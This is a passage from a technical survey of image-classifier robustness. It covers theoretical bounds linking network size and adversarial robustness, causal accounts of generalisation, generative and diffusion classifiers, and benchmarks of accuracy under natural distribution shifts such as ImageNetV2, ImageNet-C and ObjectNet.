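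This makes random labels hard to fit. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random, and take one fixed function. Since it is nearly constant, it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. One of these two sets of inputs has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits n random examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent about e^p distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

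For MNIST, n is 60,000 and d is 784. If we ignore constants, a network with 60,000 weights that met the conditions would have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784 = 28, and bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 47 million weights. Bubeck and Sellke think the relevant dimension is smaller, because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, nd is between about 1 million and 9 million. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is at least closer to these figures than 60,000 is.

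For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. They describe such estimates as highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension of the data. They assumed a couple of thousand, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, a dimension of 40 would give roughly 560 million weights, which networks already had. They point out that data packed into a small region can behave as if it had a larger dimension, so 560 million may be too low.

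The case for very large networks is weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that about n weights may then be enough. The law's conclusion also would not apply if training stopped before the network fit the noise.

### Distance to the boundary

A large Lipschitz constant means only that the output is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any image. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten also changes the constant without changing any labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with the average distance from an input to the classifier's boundary. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, a classifier with about as many weights as examples can fit noisy labels only if this average distance is at most a constant times 1/√d. To keep the distance from shrinking as d grows, the classifier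 needs about nd weights.

They also measured the distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in networks of different widths, all of which fitted at least 99% of their training labels. The distance grew with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the theorem, but wider networks may be more stable for reasons other than the one in the proof. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

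### From training images to new ones

The law of robustness concerns how smoothly a network fits its training examples, but users care about its error on new examples under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem".

Their own construction shows that a function can fit the training data smoothly without generalising. They place a smooth bump on every training example, with its height equal to the example's label, and set the function to zero everywhere else. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, so the law's count is nearly exact. On a high-dimensional sphere, however, a new point almost certainly lies outside all the bumps, so the function returns zero whatever the point's true label is.

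More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem in February 2026. Let σ² now be the squared error that noise in the labels causes for even the best predictor, and let T be a network's squared error on its unaltered training examples. If an attacker can move inputs a distance ρ, the robust error on the training set is at most (√T + Lρ)². On new examples it is at least σ², because nobody can predict fresh noise. The gap between robust test and training error is therefore at least

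σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, T = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. A smoother network has a smaller Lρ, so this guaranteed gap is larger. So if a network has memorised noise, making it smoother protects its training examples without removing the error on new ones.

From this gap, More and colleagues derived lower bounds on L. Across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as an earlier bound that ignored attacks. For MNIST's pixel count this is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01, and a thousand times as many images would hardly change it. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ, and it applies only if a constant times n^(−1/d) is smaller than σ² − T. For MNIST n^(−1/d) is about 0.99, so this condition is hard to meet unless the effective dimension is much lower. Neither bound contains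 the number of weights. The analysis uses squared loss and includes no experiments, so whether low robust test error requires nd weights is still open.

Too few examples and too few weights are thus both possible causes of fragility, but the theorems establish minimum requirements only for stated mathematical models and don't measure either shortage for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why their bound might not apply to real images. The noise may be much smaller relative to the differences between classes, or a learning method may have built-in knowledge that suits natural images, even if it would fail for most other values of θ.

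## 2018: the causal explanation of weak and strong generalisation

Too few examples or weights could make a classifier fragile whatever it was learning to predict. In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues argued that the direction of the prediction also matters. The object in front of a camera causes the photograph, and an image classifier infers the object from the photograph. On their account, we have some reason to expect a model that predicts effects from causes to keep working in new circumstances, but that reason doesn't apply to a model that infers causes from effects.

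### Reading a digit backwards

The distinction comes from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, who use handwriting as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which leaves an image. Predicting the image from the intention is causal learning, and recognising the digit from the image is anti-causal learning.

Their main assumption is that the mechanism that turns causes into effects does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If people began to write more 7s, each 7 would still look the same. For a cause C and an effect E, this means that P(E | C) stays fixed when P(C) changes. The rule for the opposite direction usually does change, because by Bayes' rule it contains P(C):

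P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

Suppose a certain ambiguous shape makes up 2% of all handwritten 7s and 1% of all handwritten 1s. Where the two digits are equally common, the shape is a 7 with probability 2/3. Where 1s are nine times as common as 7s, the probability is 0.1 × 2% / (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 1%), or about 18%. The best answer changes from 7 to 1 even though people write each digit the same way as before. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend learning P(E | C) first and then applying Bayes' rule, which lets the user put in the new P(C).

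This effect alone can't explain adversarial examples. If people trying to write a 1 almost never produce a particular clear 7, that image is still a 7 however common 1s become.

The 2012 paper also predicts when unlabelled data will help. In causal learning the inputs are causes, and their distribution carries no information about the mechanism, so extra inputs without labels should not help. They may help in anti-causal learning, where the inputs are effects. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results. In one comparison of regression methods, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets they considered anti-causal, and usually made little difference on the nine they considered causal. This is modest support, because there were few datasets and the researchers themselves decided which were causal.

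### Simple functions with difficult inverses

Kilbertus and colleagues also assume that universal, continuous laws govern the world, an assumption they call the law of continuity. A model that identified such a law should also be right about new causes. In their example, the 7s in the training set all lack a dash through the stem. A person who writes a dashed 7, or the letter G, uses the same mechanism with a different intention, so a good model of handwriting might cover these too.

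A classifier has to learn the inverse of this mechanism, and an inverse can be much harder to express and much more sensitive than the original function. One of the paper's examples is f(x) = x + sin(x). Its slope never exceeds 2 and every value comes from exactly one x, yet its inverse can't be written in terms of elementary functions. The inverse is also very sensitive near x = π, where the slope of f is zero. Raising f(x) by a millionth there requires raising x by about 0.018, or 18,000 times as much. In some ill-posed problems, such as computing a car's speed from its recorded position, the sensitivity has no limit.

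Other inverses take a lot of computation. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but the known methods for recovering them from their product become impractically slow as the primes grow. The subset sum problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given target. Checking a proposed answer only requires adding up its numbers, but a list of 60 numbers has about 10^18 subsets, and nobody knows a method that is efficient for every list.

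A model can still get a high test score, because the approximation and learning theorems also cover complicated continuous inverses. Kilbertus and colleagues give this as the main reason why anti-causal learning succeeds on benchmarks. But neither theorem applies outside the training distribution, and for the inverse there is no fixed mechanism that would justify expecting the model to be right there.

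### Continuity is not enough

The argument depends on models extrapolating well in the causal direction, and a later theorem shows that this needs more than continuity. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) considers a response that depends on its causes through an unknown function f, which may be any continuous function. If an intervention moves the causes outside the region covered by the training data, f can turn in any direction there. So for every predictor and every number c, some continuous f fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case squared error exceed the best achievable one by at least c.

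A limit on the slope restores a guarantee close to the data. Suppose f and the predictor both have slopes of at most K, and the predictor equals f on the training support. At a distance δ from the support, each differs by at most Kδ from their shared value at the nearest support point, so they differ from each other by at most 2Kδ, and their squared difference is at most 4K²δ². Christiansen and colleagues prove that the excess error stays within this bound if the change in the causes also removes the influence of hidden factors that affect both cause and response. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0016.

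This is the relevant case for adversarial changes, because they are small. But the protection comes from the limit on the slope, which would also protect a classifier that works from images to labels. A classifier with such a limit exists whenever the classes are well separated, by the margin argument. The label can therefore be a stable function of the image even if the writer's exact intention is not. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that inferring only a digit's label can be easy even when inferring the full brain state behind it is hard. The difficulty of inversion therefore better explains why a computer cannot reconstruct a whole scene from a photograph than why it mistakes a clear 7 for a 3.

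### Searching through every cause

The 2018 paper also proposes running the causal model forwards as a remedy. Its Proposition 1 assumes that a deterministic function f gives the effect of each cause, that there are finitely many causes, and that we can query f as often as we like. We can then determine whether any given effect y has a cause and, if so, find one. The proof uses a procedure that goes through the causes one at a time, computes the effect of each, and stops when the effect equals y.

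Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate this with a program that draws photorealistic pictures of three-dimensional objects. To classify a photograph of a cat, the program would draw the objects in its library from different angles until a drawing matched the photograph, and then return that object's name.

The proposition is true, but the search can be enormous. A library of 1,000 objects, with a million orientations, a million positions and 1,000 kinds of lighting for each, gives 10^18 pictures. At a million pictures per second, drawing them all would take about 32,000 years.

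Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest using an ordinary trained network to propose likely causes and the causal model to check them. Astronomers similarly estimate the masses and spins of two merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing the results with the recorded signal. A standard feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every image, so it can't run a search that takes longer for some images than for others.

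### A procedure that "cannot be fooled"

Kilbertus and colleagues conclude from Proposition 1 that their search "cannot be fooled". Each cause has one label and produces one effect, so they argue that the procedure never assigns a wrong label. No drawing of a teapot will look like a slightly noisy cat, unless an attacker can exploit flaws in the drawing program.

The conclusion does not follow from the proposition alone, because the search may find a cause of the image other than the one that produced it. A hastily written 1 and a hastily written 7 can produce identical pixels, and a photograph of a cat can be identical to a photograph of a good poster of a cat. In such cases, the search returns whichever cause it tries first. Kilbertus and colleagues assume unique solutions when they discuss inverse problems. The corollary needs at least the weaker assumption that all causes of the same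 image have the same label.

Requiring an exact match causes another problem. If no cause reproduces an image, the procedure gives no label, which Kilbertus and colleagues consider correct for an extensively manipulated image. But changing one pixel by one brightness step can also leave an image without a label. A library of 10^18 drawings would contain hardly any of the possible images of MNIST's size, so an attacker could almost always find a neighbouring image outside it. The procedure would avoid mislabelling that image only by refusing it, as a program that refuses every image would. The procedure's robust accuracy, which counts only correct labels, would be close to zero.

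Real cameras also add noise that no drawing will reproduce exactly, so a practical version has to accept approximate matches. Suppose it chooses the label of the nearest drawing. Let drawings of different classes be at least D apart, and let every genuine image lie within e of a drawing of its own class. After a change of length r, the image is at most e + r from that drawing and at least D − e − r from any drawing of another class. The label therefore stays correct as long as

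r < D/2 − e.

With D = 3 and e = 1, for example, the classifier is guaranteed to give the right label, rather than refuse, after any change shorter than 0.5. But it now has a decision boundary that a larger change can cross, and the guarantee disappears once the model's error e reaches half the distance between the classes.

### Does the image cause the label?

The causal explanation also assumes that image classification is anti-causal, which not everyone accepts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which a fictional student, Eric, takes the opposite view. People usually label a benchmark's images by looking at them. The pixels cause the annotator's judgement, which causes the label, so a classifier that predicts the label from the pixels is predicting an effect from its cause.

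Eric accepts that some labels are not caused by the image. For example, if the image is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, both reflect the state of the tissue.

Both accounts can be true of the same photograph. A cat causes the image, and the image causes an annotator to write "cat". The accounts differ in whether "label" means the animal or the annotation, which match unless the annotator makes a mistake. This choice of meaning affects what the causal argument predicts, but it can't affect what a network learns, because the network receives the same pairs of images and labels either way.

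Schölkopf, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, put its claim more cautiously in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), as a hypothesis that in causal learning adversarial examples should be impossible "or at least harder to find". Adversarial examples for photograph recognition are very easy to find. If labels are annotators' judgements, the task is causal, and this would count against the hypothesis. If labels stand for the objects themselves, the task is anti-causal, and the failures fit the hypothesis but do not test its prediction for causal tasks.

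A further difficulty for the explanation by unstable inverses is that networks trained to imitate human annotators are also unstable. A person's answer stays the same when the pixels change imperceptibly, so the annotator's rule is stable around clear images, yet the networks that learn it are not. Eric explains such failures by arguing that learning from data can still go wrong in a causal task if the test inputs lie outside the training support, or if there are too few examples or weights.

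Arjovsky and colleagues also built a task with both causal directions. They gave MNIST digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label. The digit is therefore a cause of the label, and the colour is an effect. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set.

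An ordinary network relied mostly on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% on the training sets to 17.1% on the test set. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0% on the test set. Invariant risk minimisation, the paper's proposed method, looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training set, and it reached 66.9% on the test set. As the causal argument predicts, the rule from effect to cause failed when conditions changed. Because the researchers chose which relation would change, the experiment can't show how often this happens in real photographs.

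### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

The 2018 paper cites several defences as evidence that causal models improve robustness. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated one of them, PixelDefend. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) explains why defences like PixelDefend fail. These defences use a generative model, which can produce new images, to replace the input with a similar but more realistic image. They then pass that image to an ordinary classifier, which is as easy to fool as before.

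Schott and colleagues trained ten generative models, one for each digit, instead of an ordinary classifier. Each model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. To classify an image, their method, which they call analysis by synthesis, searches each model for the code whose output best matches the image. It tries 8,000 random codes, improves the best of them in 50 gradient steps, then compares the ten matches, penalising unusual codes. This is close to a practical version of Proposition 1, with latent codes in place of causes.

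The table gives accuracy on MNIST after the strongest of many attacks. In the last column, an attack can change up to 12 pixels by any amount.

| Classifier | Unaltered | l2, 1.5 | l-infinity, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Label of the nearest training image | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
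| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, inputs rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Adversarial training worked well only against the l-infinity attacks used in training. Analysis by synthesis did much better against the other two types of attack. The smallest changes that fooled it often made sense to people, because the altered digits looked halfway between two classes. It also did not classify images of noise with high confidence, unlike the ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

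The method compares images by Euclidean distance, which helps to explain its 8% under l-infinity attacks. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 8.4, more than five times the l2 limit. Rounding the pixels undoes most such changes, but it also lets an attacker flip a grey pixel with a tiny change, which helps to explain the drop from 80% to 39% in the l2 column.

Schott and colleagues also derived a guarantee from the distances between the input and the best matches. On average it covers changes up to a length of 0.69, provided the search finds the closest match in each model. The smallest successful changes found had a median length of 2.3. A better attack might find shorter ones, especially since the search makes a useful gradient hard to compute. To reduce this risk, they included attacks that need no gradient and one designed for their method.

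Schölkopf cites these results in support of the causal hypothesis. They do show that checking a digit against a model of how each class looks can make a classifier much more robust. But the method was slow and did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 54%.

### Nearly perfect models can still fail

More capable generative models did not solve the problem. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) used flow models, which compute a probability density for every image and class. A classifier can apply Bayes' rule to these densities, and it can also reject an image that is improbable under every class. A good enough model might therefore either classify an adversarial example correctly or reject it.

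Fetaya and colleagues proved that no such guarantee holds in general, even if the model's distribution is extremely close to the true one. Their construction uses 784 dimensions and an attacker who may move a point by 0.1. Points in class A lie at distances between 1 and 1.1 from the origin, except for one in every 10^10, which lies inside the ball of radius 1. Points in class B lie at distances between 2 and 3, except for one in every 10^20, which also lies inside the ball. If the classes are equally common, a point inside the ball almost certainly belongs to A.

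A model could be exactly right about B but spread A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This hardly changes the distribution of A, because almost all of that ball's volume is near its surface. Only about one part in 3 × 10^32 lies within distance 1 of the origin. But inside the smaller ball, the model makes B about 3 × 10^12 times as likely as A. Moving an ordinary point of class A inwards by 0.1 therefore makes the model label it B with near certainty. The model also assigns the moved point a higher density, so a test for improbable images doesn't detect the attack.

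Fetaya and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Their flow model, trained only to model images, classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. A CIFAR-10 label carries at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while the model needed roughly 10,000 bits to describe an image's pixels. Getting the class right therefore hardly affected its training score. Giving the label more weight and changing the model raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84.0%.

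They then attacked the improved models with a method that starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image, avoiding any input the model would reject. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifier undetected for every image, within an l2 distance of 0.13. On MNIST, it never succeeded, even within a distance of 1.5.

To find out why, the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes. The MNIST model assigned low probability to blended digits and accepted every intermediate image for only 0.5% of pairs. The CIFAR-10 model accepted every intermediate image for all 1,179 pairs, and assigned the blends a slightly higher probability on average than real photographs. An attacker could therefore change a CIFAR-10 image from one class to another without producing an intermediate image that the model would reject.

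The difference seems to come from how much images of the same class vary. If we know that a digit is a 7, we can predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell us the cat's pose, position or background. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by replacing the black background of MNIST digits with photographs from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now accepted blended images, as the CIFAR-10 model had.

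### Diffusion classifiers and shortcuts

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since made it practical to build generative classifiers for photographs. During training, the network receives an image with added noise, together with its class, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new image x, the method adds noise ε at a random level t, which gives xₜ, and calculates

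average over ε and t of ‖predicted noise(xₜ, y) − ε‖²

for each class y. It chooses the class with the smallest error. If the method uses 100 noise samples per class, classifying one image into 1,000 classes takes 100,000 runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones, which directly learn the probability of a label given an image. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may stop doing so elsewhere, such as water behind a water bird. The researchers trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using the changed test data. The comparison included ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

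| Benchmark and measure | Ordinary training | Best of the four ordinary-classifier methods | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon cell images, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW satellite images, worst region in a later period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

A group here is a combination of label and shortcut. Blond men are one such group, and they are so rare in CelebA that ordinary networks learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. The diffusion classifier had the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative on CelebA was only half a percentage point. On Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW it also did better than the other methods on new images from the training distribution, so part of its advantage there may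 come from better weak generalisation.

Li and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that the training objective makes the difference. Once an ordinary classifier can label most examples using a shortcut, its loss on them is low, so training does little to make it learn other features. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the bird as well as the water. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label, so the results support generative classifiers without settling the causal dispute. However, in a simplified task with Gaussian data, Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers do better for some combinations of shortcut strength and noise.

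The benchmarks in the table involve rare groups and new domains, not adversarial changes. Li and colleagues cite other work in which generative classifiers resisted adversarial attacks better, but also evidence that robustness to adversarial changes does not bring robustness to natural changes in the data.

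## 2018 to 2026: accuracy on new photographs and altered images

An attacker searches for the change to a particular image that most harms the classifier's prediction. Cameras, weather and unfamiliar places also change images, but nobody chooses these changes to fool the classifier. From 2017 onwards, several groups measured how much accuracy classifiers lose to these ordinary changes. Some altered existing test images by a fixed rule, and others collected new photographs.

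### Moving an image by one pixel

One of the mildest changes is to move the picture slightly. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using two versions of each that differed by one pixel in position or size. The object, background and lighting stay the same, so the test isolates position and size. One variant cropped the photograph to a random square and then moved the square by a pixel. Another shrank the photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved it there.

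A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the two versions different labels for 14% of the cropped images and 29% of the images on a black canvas. Another ResNet-50, supplied with different software, did so for 6% and 20%. These figures count all changed labels, including some changes from one wrong label to another. Azulay and Weiss did not search for a harmful shift, as an attacker would.

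The result is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so moving an object should only move the network's response to it. Azulay and Weiss attribute the result to the common practice of keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one. Suppose a unit responds only when a cat's ear is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. That layer then receives the response to an ear at position 10 but not to one at position 11. By its last layer, one of the six networks keeps only every 60th position in each direction, so only 1 in 3,600 shifts is guaranteed to leave its output unchanged.

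Training on randomly cropped and resized images did not solve the problem, because the networks learned to ignore small shifts only in pictures that resembled typical training images. Smoothing the networks' internal responses before discarding some of them helped only partly. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that newer networks still make errors when images undergo small, realistic changes of this kind.

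Larger shifts and rotations reduce accuracy more. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. People can usually still recognise the object after such changes.

| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
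| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random ones | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 on a regular grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Even a single random movement, not chosen by an attacker, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by a third. Cropped corners do not explain the losses. Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around the ImageNet images so that nothing was cut off, and trained a network on the bordered images. Random movements still lowered its accuracy from 73.6% to 46.6%.

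Adversarial training against small pixel changes offered little protection here. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy on the worst grid position from 26.0% to 1.2%. Rotating a digit keeps its shape but changes many pixel values by much more than such training covers.

### Noise, blur and weather

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include sensor noise, blur from a moving camera, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The scene and the label stay the same, so the benchmark measures only the effect of image quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they want to test networks on kinds of corruption that were not in the training data.

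Unlike robust accuracy, a score on ImageNet-C is an average. For each corruption, it compares a network with AlexNet:

corruption error = sum of the network's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates.

ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7%, but it did better than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it made fewer errors to begin with, mislabelling 23.9% of unaltered images against AlexNet's 43.5%. If AlexNet mislabels 80% of the images with some corruption, a ratio of 76.7% means that ResNet-50 mislabels 61.4% of them. The corruption has then added 36.5 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 37.5 to ResNet-50's. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's measurements, too, corruption raised the error rate by about the same amount for AlexNet and the ResNets.

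The gains also varied by type of alteration. ResNet-50's ratio was 57% for brightness changes but 89% for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and measures how often the predicted label flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing made predictions considerably more stable on these sequences, so a defence that attackers had already broken could still help against ordinary disturbances.

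Average accuracy across noise levels can hide a sharp drop from one level to the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained small networks on MNIST digits with little or no noise and then tested them on noisier ones. The ordinarily trained networks that did best at a noise level of 0.32 (the standard deviation, with pixel values from 0 to 1) averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level, 47.7% at 0.40 and 26.5% at 0.48. A larger network, a ResNet-50, scored 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8% at the same three levels. Good results under moderate noise were a poor guide to results under slightly stronger noise.

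### Collecting the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they again took photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave workers on the same crowdsourcing platform the original instructions for checking them. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images and differs from the original only in small, unintended ways.

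Every classifier lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

Overuse of the old test set does not fit the results either. If researchers had tuned their classifiers to its particular images, later classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Instead, they tended to lose slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers almost exactly matched their original accuracies.

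In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues identified a reason the new images might be harder despite all this care. One way to match two test sets is by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. With only a few workers per image, a high frequency is partly luck, so images picked for it tend to score lower when measured again. After they measured again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 therefore seems to come from photographs whose class was also less clear to people.

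### Odd angles and new places

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, asked crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes, and assigned the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle at random. This removed clues that networks can use in ImageNet, which often shows an object against a typical background and from one of a few angles. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, performance dropped by 40–45% compared with ImageNet for networks ranging from AlexNet to the best of 2018.

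Background was only part of the difficulty. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) gave networks the isolated object instead of the whole scene and recovered only around 10–15% of the reported drop in accuracy. He also found that people struggle to recognise many ObjectNet images, so some of the drop does not reflect a fault in the networks.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested how well a network classifies photographs from new places. They used images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. They trained the network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. All the sites are in one region and have the same species, so they differ mainly in background and lighting.

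The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites, so it probably did not cause the difference in error rates. *WildIng* (2026) combines these photographs with others from the African savanna to study the larger move from one continent to another.

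### Why rankings survive

The scores on all these test sets belong to networks from before 2020 and are now history. A regularity in them has lasted better. Although every classifier did worse on ImageNetV2, the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line summarises their new accuracies well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined how widely such lines occur. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to recent neural networks, each on an old test set and a new one. Before fitting a line, they converted each accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the rescaled accuracies on the new test set that is explained by the line.

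| Old test set | New test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

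On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing the model size, training time or number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Wherever such a line holds, a researcher who raises a classifier's old score can expect its new score to rise too. This is a good reason to keep using standard benchmarks to compare classifiers, even though their scores are a poor guide to how accurate a classifier will be on other images.

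Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on Gaussian data. Suppose a linear classifier's scores have mean m for the positive class and −m for the negative class, with standard deviation s in both. Its accuracy, rescaled as above, is then m/s. If new conditions double every standard deviation, this value halves for every classifier, so all the classifiers fall on one line.

Other changes break the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the change. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another uses a feature with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both have an accuracy of 84%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 76% and the second's to 54%. The second loses more because the noise is much larger than its feature. Miller and colleagues found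 that Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images is one such exception.

Another exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with higher accuracy on the old distribution can have lower accuracy on the new one if the training data contain wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task.

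### Effective robustness

If better classifiers usually do better on all test sets, high accuracy on a new test set does not by itself show that a classifier is unusually robust. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the classifier's accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy that the line fitted to standard classifiers predicts from its accuracy on the old test set.

ResNet-152, for example, has 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The line for ImageNetV2 predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy is 67.0%. ResNet-152's effective robustness is 0.3 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about 0.9. A classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy that reached 72% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points.

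*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust did not make them more robust to natural changes, which are differences between sets of real photographs. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial perturbations, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that left most of the drop in accuracy between the original and new photographs.

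### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, was a much bigger exception. It learns to match images with their accompanying text from a very large collection of such pairs. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the one that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark's own images.

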